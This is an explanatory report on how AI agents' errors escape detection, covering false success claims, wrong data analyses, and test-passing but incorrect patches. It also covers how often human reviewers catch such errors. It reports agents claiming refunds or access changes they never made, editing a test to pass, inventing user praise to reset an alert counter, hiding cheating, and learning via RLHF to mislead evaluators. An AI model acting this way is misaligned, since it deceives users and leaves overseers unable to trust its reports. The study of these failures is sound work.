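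The researchers then asked how many failures would have passed simpler checks. Among 79,853 failed runs from 12 models, 85% ended cleanly, meaning the agent signed off without asking a question. In 81%, the agent had also made at least one tool call that changes records, and in 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. These are not rates of false success, because an agent that politely declines a request also ends cleanly. But they indicate that a company learns little from seeing that its agent finished, called the right sort of tool and got no error at the end. When the program compared the records, it found a wrong value in 78% of the failures, an unintended extra change in 43% and a missing change in 25%.

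Each model attempted each task 20 times. Two models with nearly the same average success rate could distribute their failures very differently:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
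| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra tends to fail on the same tasks each time, so a company that tries each kind of request a few times before launch will find most of the requests it shouldn't give the agent. Kimi-K3 passed 408 of the 507 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. One success on such a task is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed, but a clerk who has seen the agent handle a request correctly may see less reason to check it the next time.

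In one of the published transcripts, an employee with read-only access to an internal system asks for permission to edit. The agent calls the tool that grants access and gets an error, because the employee already has access to that system. The agent should have revoked the read-only access, then granted edit access and recorded the change in a ticket. It does none of this but tells the employee that it has updated the access.

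In another transcript, the agent reports its work accurately, but the work is wrong. A car-insurance customer asks for more time to pay, and the agent sees from the account that the customer has already had two extensions, the most the policy allows. It grants a third and says so. Because the report matches what the agent did, catching the error requires comparing the action with the policy.

### Right result, broken procedure

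An agent can also reach the correct end state but break a rule, misinform the customer or ignore part of the request on the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a run a "corrupt success". A false success has the wrong end state, so a company that counts only false successes will miss every corrupt one.

The researchers, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. GPT-5 served as the judge. It received the company policy, the correct solution and the full transcript, and checked each run for six kinds of violation:

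- taking an action that the policy forbids
- misstating the policy
- claiming an action that the agent did not take
- misreporting data, such as a price
- disregarding the customer's stated wishes
- leaving a question unanswered

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. In the retail tasks, counting violations as failures lowered GPT-5's success rate as an agent from 79% to 58%, which doubled its error rate from 21% to 42%. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking from 61% to 27%, reversing their ranking.

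Human reviewers checked all 131 corrupt successes that Cao's judge had flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This is a much better record than that of Advani's judges, but Cao's judge had to identify a specific violation in the transcript, while Advani's had to determine whether the whole task was complete. The reviewers also checked only flagged runs, so their results don't show how many violations Cao's judge missed.

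The six violations are not equally serious. An invented cancellation rule and an unanswered question both disqualify a run, but the first could cost a customer hundreds of dollars and the second may cost nothing. A few of the successes also occurred because the benchmark's simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out.

Some corrupt successes also contain false claims. After customers confirmed an action, GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry it out but made no tool call. Such claims were among the 19% of its airline violations in which its words did not match its actions. Advani's count would exclude them because it covers only runs with a wrong end state.

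### What developers report about their own models

Developers test for false claims before they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of how honestly a model summarizes a coding session. The model receives a transcript that is presented as its own work and shows clear problems, such as failing tests or missing features. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seems to have done a great job. The summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention these problems.

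Earlier Claude models failed this test more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized the card, reports rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. A company can't use these rates to estimate how often its coding agent will hide a failure. Anthropic took the transcripts from training runs in which the original model had misled the user, so they are unusually likely to elicit a misleading summary. They are also shorter than transcripts with similar failures in real use, and the tested model summarizes another model's work instead of its own. Anthropic still expects the ranking of models to carry over to real use.

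In a second test in the same card, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 95% of the time. The prompts are again harder than average, because Anthropic selected ones on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had made up an answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often a model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done during training. On a shared set of training tasks, an automated classifier designed to flag only clear-cut cases flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.16% to 0.30% for more recent models and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These rates can't be compared with the far higher ones in the summary test, because they leave out subtler misstatements and cover all episodes, including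 those in which the model had nothing to hide.

The same card describes a false claim from Anthropic's own use of the model. Fable 5.1 had to count consecutive alerts that no human had responded to. It once reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic found erratic behavior of this general kind in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's outputs. A false reset is hard to notice, though, because the counter is meant to track when nobody is paying attention to the alerts.

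### Why agents claim success

One likely cause is training that rewards the appearance of completion. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever receives a high score. If the score depends only on the end state, an agent that fails to issue a refund gets zero whether it admits the failure or falsely confirms the refund, although the admitted failure costs the airline $5 and the false confirmation costs it $200. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox's pass-or-fail verdicts and raised its success rate from 52% to 61%, but such verdicts would not teach the model to admit failure on the 39% of tasks it still failed. If the scoring can be fooled, a convincing false claim may score higher than an honest admission.

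There is good evidence that training can reward shortcuts. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use training environments either encouraged cheating or made it possible. Some presented a login screen without supplying a password, so the model could do better by guessing one. In a separate test with the same kind of obstacle, every production Claude model tried to get credentials in every run. This evidence is about actions, so any conclusion about false reports is an inference.

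Warnings against cheating may make reports less honest. In another test from the Fable 5 card, Claude models worked on problems whose answers they could come across by accident in files they were not supposed to use. When the instructions described using such an answer as cheating, all the models became less likely to say in their final explanation that they had used one.

Agents also carry on after tool errors without addressing them, as in the access request. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main visible fault, and an average of 80% contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup from which the agent did not recover. For GPT-6 Astra the share was 97%. These shares are inflated because runs that also had other faults were still counted in this category, and they include runs in which the agent told the user about the problem. Still, they suggest that the log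 often contains evidence of a failure even when the last tool result shows no error. In many of AppWorld's false successes, however, the agent read records without any error, changed nothing and reported success.

Reasoning before answering does not reliably prevent false reports of success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which had the highest false-success share on τ2-bench, writes out its reasoning first. Advani found that in its false successes, the agent reasoned that the requested action should have worked, without checking the database, and then told the customer that it had. The reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in these runs, compared with 486 for other models. Because this comparison is between models, it cannot show whether Qwen writes longer reasoning when it is wrong than when it is right, or whether the reasoning causes the false claims.

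## How do wrong figures and faulty code pass for correct work?

Wrong figures and faulty code are harder to detect than a false claim that a refund was issued, because the agent did the work and has a result to show. Its program ran without an error and produced the expected kind of output, such as a dollar amount, a table, or a patch (a set of changes to a program) that passes the tests. Spotting the mistake usually requires a fact that isn't in the output.

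### Mistakes in a refund report

Suppose the airline's agent writes a program to add up the refunds paid in June. The payment system records the date and time of each refund, and the program includes every refund up to "June 30". The database treats a date without a time as midnight at the start of that day, so the program leaves out the refunds from June 30. At $10,000 a day, the manager sees a total of $290,000 instead of $300,000, and nothing about it looks wrong. The manager could catch the error by checking the date of the latest refund in the total.

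A wrong unit can be just as hard to notice. If the share of bookings refunded rises from 4% to 6%, it has risen by two percentage points, or 50%. A manager who reads that it rose by 2% will see no cause for concern, and can't find the mistake without the two original shares.

Even a huge error can pass if the reader doesn't know what size of number to expect. In *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026), an agent that the researchers had set up to be overtrusting reported an Eddington ratio of about 560 for a black hole, when the right answer was about 0.5. This ratio compares a black hole's brightness with a theoretical limit for its mass. The agent also noted that it had confirmed the formula and the units.

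Joins are another common source of wrong totals. A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared value, such as a booking number. Suppose three refunds of $686, $200 and $114 total $1,000. To break that total down by route, the agent joins the refunds to a table of flights. The $686 booking has an outbound and a return flight, so its refund now appears in two rows and the total becomes $1,686. Comparing the row counts would expose the duplication, since three refunds went in and four rows came out, but the manager sees only the total.

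*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a much larger duplication. The task was to average hourly measurements of geomagnetic activity from three files. These had no header row, so the program took the first row of data as the column names. When it joined the tables, the result had 260 times as many rows as it should have, and the program raised no exception. A total 260 times too large would stand out, but an average stays within the range of the data however often rows repeat. A rule that flags any table growing more than fivefold caught the error.

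Joins can also lose data. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's join that silently dropped a whole year because joins of that type keep only rows with a match in both tables. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, lists similar errors by agents that understood the task, such as joining on the wrong column or sorting a ranking in the wrong direction.

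Missing data causes a different problem if the program fills the gaps with a default value. Suppose eight refunds took ten days each and two have no payment date because they are still unpaid. A program that counts the missing delays as zero reports an average of eight days, which makes the airline look faster. Counting the missing dates would expose the error. Agents sometimes replace a whole result with a substitute. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce findings from astrophysics papers, they occasionally submitted fallback answers or simplified the method they had been told to follow.

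A program can also catch an exception and continue running. Suppose the agent adds up twelve monthly files with a program that skips any file it cannot process. The March file uses a different name for the amounts column, so the program skips it and reports $1.1 million for the year instead of $1.2 million. If the program had not been written to skip files, it would have crashed on the March file with an error naming the missing column. Instead, someone has to notice that it read only eleven of the twelve files.

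In the last case, the agent changes the check instead of the result. A test of the airline's refund code requires a $636 refund for a $686 fare with a $50 cancellation fee. The agent's code leaves out the fee and returns $686, so the test fails. The agent then edits the test to accept any positive amount. The developer sees that every test passes and would have to look at the changes to the test file to learn why.

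### Silent errors and crashes in data analysis

How often such mistakes get through depends on how the agent works. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. One kind of question was about the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. A correct answer needed the right dataset, filters, layout, values and unit. If a program ran and produced output in the required format but got any of these wrong, Necula counted the result as a silent error.

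The model answered each question three times under each of four conditions, for 90 runs per condition. In the first, it received only the question, the name of the dataset and the output format. In the second, it also received a card listing the dataset's codes and units. The last two conditions also allowed up to two retries after a visible failure. In one of them the model saw the error message, and in the other it got only the same request again.

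| What the model received | Correct | Silent errors | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25 | 46 | 19 |
| Question and data card | 46 | 23 | 21 |
| Data card, retries with error messages | 69 | 21 | 0 |
| Data card, retries without error messages | 69 | 18 | 3 |

Without the card, the model's most common error was choosing the wrong slice of the data. The card reduced these errors from 39 to 4, which accounts for most of the drop in silent errors. Retries raised accuracy from 51% to 77% but had little effect on silent errors, because only a visible failure triggers a retry. Of the 20 runs that the model retried with error messages, 14 ended with a correct answer and 6 with a wrong one that looked fine.

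These retries improve the agent, but none of its remaining errors causes a crash. If staff notice only visible failures, the catch rate therefore falls from 48% (21 of 44 errors) to zero. At the airline's costs, this raises the required accuracy from 91% to 95%.

The number of silent errors also depends on how fully the task defines a correct answer. In an earlier run, Necula did not tell the model how to label rankings or units. Accuracy with retries and error messages was 53% in that run instead of 77%, largely because the scoring program rejected correct figures with unexpected labels. The study covers only one model, with its reasoning switched off, and only questions that name the dataset to use.

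Yan and colleagues audited DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent delivered no result in 84 tasks. In another 405, or 42% of the tasks where it delivered a result, the result looked normal but was wrong. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it leaves out partly wrong results. The most common fault was using the wrong data or scope (18% of delivered results), followed by faulty transformations, such as bad joins (12%).

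In one task, DS-STAR had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Its code joined them without specifying which rows matched, so it paired every row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. A person reading the table would probably wonder about the extra rows, but a program that takes it as input might not check.

### Did the astrophysics agent notice its own errors?

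Scientists often use an agent because they don't know the answer, so a plausible wrong result is hard to recognize. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research system, on 18 astrophysics problems with reference answers.

Fourteen of the problems were calculations with CAMB, a program that models the radiation left over from the early universe. Rawat and Flek tested three setups: a language model alone, CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation, and CMBAgent with it. They ran each problem ten times in each setup, for 420 runs. A run counted as executed if it produced a file with enough numbers over the right range. They then compared each run's settings and numbers with a reference solution and scored the run from 0 to 1.

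The language model alone failed visibly in about 91% of runs. Without the documentation, CMBAgent produced an acceptable file in 62% of runs, but about 47% of all its runs had broadly correct settings and wrong numbers. With the documentation, it produced an acceptable file in 96% of runs, and its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.85.

Most of the remaining errors came from two problems. In one, most runs left out an option that controls how CAMB scales its output, so the numbers were off by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent calculated a correct value for each angular scale, then replaced every value with the average. In both cases, the files had the right shape. A cosmologist would probably spot the first error from the size of the numbers, and could find the second by plotting the values, which would show a flat line instead of a curve.

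The other four problems were research tasks, which CMBAgent attempted five times each in a longer mode with planning and review. Rawat and Flek checked whether it reported known faults in its results, and it failed on all four tasks.

One task was to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy from the galaxy's rotation. The agent's estimates from five runs differed by a factor of about 800, and none was close to the published value. In one run, the agent noted that its plot was elongated, a sign that the data could not determine the mass, but it did not add a caveat to any of the five estimates. A user who ran the agent once would have seen a single mass with a margin of error. Comparing the five runs would have revealed the problem.

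In another task, the agent used supernova data to estimate the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. These data alone cannot determine the constant, because the result also depends on how bright supernovas really are. In every completed run, the agent still presented its value as a measurement. Rawat and Flek say the agent added the Hubble constant without authorization, but their published prompt includes a request for it, so the agent's only fault was failing to warn that the data were insufficient.

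Runs on the exoplanet and gravitational lens tasks also produced inconsistent or biased estimates without caveats. Four of the five lensing runs produced no usable output, a failure that a user would have noticed.

Twenty research runs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the study used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models. The change across the three CAMB setups is more informative. Help that got more programs to run also raised the share of failures that were silent errors, as in Necula's study.

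### Plausible patches and correct ones

Software projects usually have tests, so a developer can check an agent's code without knowing what the code should look like. Researchers in automated program repair learned early that a plausible patch, meaning one that passes the tests, may not be correct. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reexamined GenProg, a system that searched through possible edits until a program passed its tests. GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 faults, but the paper found correct patches for only 2 of the 105.

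For 37 of the 55 faults, the patched programs gave wrong outputs even on the inputs used in the tests. Some tests checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, regardless of its output. Of the 110 patches that passed proper tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Removing a feature can make a test pass if the test never uses that feature. When the researchers corrected and extended the tests, GenProg found no patches in the runs that had previously produced incorrect ones.

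Coding agents are far more capable than GenProg, but researchers often score them much the same way. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's full test suite on patches from three coding tools that had passed the benchmark. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. Newer agents still break existing features. In *TensorBench* (2026), 16% of the patches from Claude 4.7 and 24% of those from Codex 5.5 made at least one existing test fail. A team that runs its full test suite would see these failures before release.

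To find errors that even the full set of tests missed, Wang and colleagues had a language model try to write tests on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches and found 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

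One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that creating an ordinary point sometimes raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check in the setting where this happened. This removed the unwanted error but also made SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. Trying to create such a point would reveal the fault.

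*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share of wrong patches. GPT-5 wrote tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran, then created plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fix and wrote more tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (20%) from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

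Under stronger tests, the leading agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If those tests are right, the agent's error rate is 37.8%, and the original tests catch 56% of its errors. A team that relied on the original tests would accept a wrong patch for about one issue in six.

Some of the rejected patches may be correct. Yu and colleagues found that their tests for 53 of the 500 issues required details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests by hand. Excluding these issues still leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the passing patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) warns that the tests may also require behavior that the issue did not specify, because they derive from the official fix. OpenAI similarly criticizes the tests that developers write for their own fixes, which can reject valid alternatives.

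An example from *SWE-ABS* is open to this objection. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The official fix first converts the password to text because the new method accepts only text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion but passed because the original test used only the password "secret". A numeric password would make them fail, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords.

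Running the agent again may not reveal a wrong patch. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with each model attempting each task five times. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches failed. Mehta calls these failures silent because a company that tracks only whether the agent submitted a patch would miss them, although running the tests exposes every one.

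Mehta found that failed patches for the same task resembled each other much more than patches for different tasks, and concludes that the agent tends to repeat the same misreading. This is weak evidence, since two attempts to fix the same bug are likely to change similar code. But if the conclusion is right, comparing runs would not have helped here, unlike with the dark matter estimates, because the runs would agree on the wrong answer.

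Code with security flaws can pass tests too, like the repair that kept a dangerous operating-system command. Of the 170 silent failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed, 42 kept a dangerous call. Another 22 lacked a protection that the task required. In 9, the code looked safe on its own, but its security depended on how a company would deploy it, which the task did not specify.

Project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, apply a broader standard than any test. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 agent-written patches, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the agents'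 passing patches.

That half is not an estimate of the silent-error rate, because it includes patches that maintainers rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, as well as patches that failed to fix the issue or broke other code. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

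### Fabricated citations

Court filings are unusual because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look for errors in them. When an AI tool invents a precedent, the citation can look entirely normal, with party names, a court and a page number, but searching a legal database shows that the case doesn't exist.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them decided that year. The count tripled in less than ten months, which could reflect more fake citations, more careful checking, or both.

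The database understates the problem. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Someone has to look up the citation, the court has to address it in a decision, and Charlotin has to learn of that decision. If, hypothetically, people noticed half of all filings with fake citations, courts wrote about half of those, and the database included 80% of the resulting decisions, its 2,184 cases would represent about 10,900 filings. The actual number of filings exceeds the database's count if any of these shares is below 100%.

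Lawyers who use specialized tools still have to catch errors before they file. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. These rates cover the tools' answers and don't measure how many false citations reach a court.

Some kinds of false citation are harder to catch than others. Riana Pfefferkorn notes that Charlotin's categories include false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of what a case decided, and cases that later courts have overturned. A simple search can expose an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to find that it was misrepresented, so the database probably misses a larger share of misrepresented cases than of invented ones.

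Consultants' reports also have footnotes, but no opposing lawyer checks them. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic noticed references to works that did not exist. The academic could read the report because the government had published it. When a report goes only to the client, a false reference goes unnoticed unless the client looks it up.

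## How well do people catch an agent's errors?

Many companies rely on a person to check an agent's work before anyone acts on it. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Unlike a survey, an experiment with planted errors can measure how many errors such checks find, because the researchers know which errors are there.

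### Programmers reviewing code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two it passed the checks but contained a planted bug. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when they were satisfied. They fixed 28 of the 71 planted bugs that had passed the checks, or 39%.

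In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often only by rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. They fixed the bug in 26 of the 40 cases in which they examined a risk specific to the task, and in only 2 of the other 31. In five cases, they produced output that exposed the bug but didn't recognize it. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether the bug was fixed, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the bug remained. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which bugs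 the researchers planted.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested programmers on a smaller unit of work, the assertion. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a function's result meets a condition and raises an error if it doesn't. In one example, a function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, each listed once. The AI-written assertion looked reasonable but rejected some correct results when the first list contained a number twice.

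Each of 86 programmers spent 45 to 60 minutes judging ten assertions, half of which were wrong. They recognized 49% of the wrong assertions and accepted 74% of the correct ones, with about equal confidence. Flipping a coin would catch about as many wrong assertions, but it would reject half of the correct ones, while the programmers rejected 26%. If a better model got only 5% of assertions wrong and the programmers judged them at the same rates, only about one rejection in eleven would be justified.

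### Web research, messages to patients and X-ray experiments

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart contained two.

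In the third study, participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each. They used either the agent's ordinary step-by-step log or a new interface that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that participants recognized 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) in each condition. The new interface cut the average time to recognize an error from 271 to 230 seconds. It also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

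Doctors caught fewer errors in messages to patients. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes one draft that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five doctors flagged it. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and one doctor corrected all four.

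| Study | Reviewers | Work reviewed | Share containing silent errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Short Python functions | 33% | 39% |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | Assertions about code | 50% | 49% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology employees | Answers from web research | 50% | 54% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | Replies to patients | 22% | 33% |

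If the airline's clerks caught errors at these rates, the refund agent would have to be 90% to 93% accurate to break even, compared with 95% without review. Even at the highest rate in the table, the agent would have to be 99.8% accurate to keep silent errors below 0.1%.

There is less evidence from data analysis in real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. These shares are not comparable with those in the table, because other agents were also looking for errors and may have found some first.

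*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. People may try harder when a mistake has consequences. One of Dissanayake's participants said the tasks felt low stakes and did not seem worth more effort. But participants in these experiments had more reason to expect errors. At least a fifth of the work was wrong in every study in the table, while a clerk who reviews the work of a 99% accurate agent sees, on average, one error in a hundred cases.

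### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied these lapses in pilots and other users of automated systems long before language models. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes, covers aviation, medicine and the military, and distinguishes two tendencies. Complacency means checking a system less because it seems reliable, as when a clerk stops opening the fare rules. Automation bias means accepting a system's output without independent verification, even when contrary evidence is available, as when a clerk sees that the rules forbid a refund but approves it because the agent recommends it. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip verification more often when they have a lot to think about.

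Wrong advice can sway experts even when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

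A randomized trial found a smaller effect with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group. If the whole difference arose in the three faulty cases, the doctors got about 62% of those right. That figure includes doctors who never saw the errors, so it is not a pure catch rate. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

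Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% overall, but in 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and answers that seemed supported may have been more plausible in other ways. Still, the result suggests a risk in Ahuja's document-review scheme, where citations let reviewers skip half of the output.

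Wrong advice seems to have swayed people less in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so 7% understates how often experts gave in when wrong advice contradicted a correct judgment. They switched from a wrong judgment to a correct one only 29 times. Time pressure did not make them give in to wrong advice more often, but when they did give in under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

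### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

One explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Another explanation is that people's attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of images and attributed most of the misses at low prevalence to mind wandering.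 *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained searchers such as radiologists and airport security officers.

It is unclear how far this carries over to text and code. The established examples include letters, road hazards, luggage and medical images, where people have to notice something in a picture or scene. A reviewer of an agent's report often doesn't know what an error would look like, and may find it by calculation rather than by noticing it. Someone who adds up the invoices every month will catch a wrong total no matter how rare such errors are. But a clerk who has just read 200 correct refund messages could easily expect the next one to be correct too, or stop paying attention.

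Studies of AI review offer a little evidence of this. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 silent bugs that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. None of the four experiments in the table varied the error rate, though, so they can't show how much the catch rate falls as an agent improves.

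### When the agent improves and the catch rate falls

Suppose, for illustration, that the airline's agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the clerks' catch rate also falls, from 80% to 20%. The silent-error rate then falls only from 2% (0.10 × 0.20) to 1.6% (0.02 × 0.80). In 1,000 requests, the agent makes 80 fewer errors, but the number that nobody catches falls only from 20 to 16. The airline would have expected 4 if it had assumed that the catch rate would stay at 80%.

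The better agent is still worth having, because at the airline's costs its value per 1,000 requests rises from $4,600 to $6,580, though it would have reached $8,920 with the old catch rate. The number of uncaught errors can even increase if the clerks were more careful to begin with, for example from 10 to 16 at an initial catch rate of 90%.

The low-prevalence effect alone is unlikely to cut the catch rate from 80% to 20%. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold while targets became fifty times rarer, so missed targets fell from 3.5% of images to 0.3%. Such a large drop in the catch rate would need some further cause, such as reviewers deciding that checking is no longer worth the effort.

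The mix of errors can also change. Suppose 80 of the original 100 errors were obvious and 20 were subtle, and the clerks caught all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. If the improved agent makes 4 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, the catch rate falls from 80% to 20% even though the clerks are as careful as before. The retries in Necula's statistics study similarly removed the crashes but left the wrong figures.

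Training can also make the remaining errors more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. Because these ratings are an imperfect guide to correctness, the model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when it was wrong.

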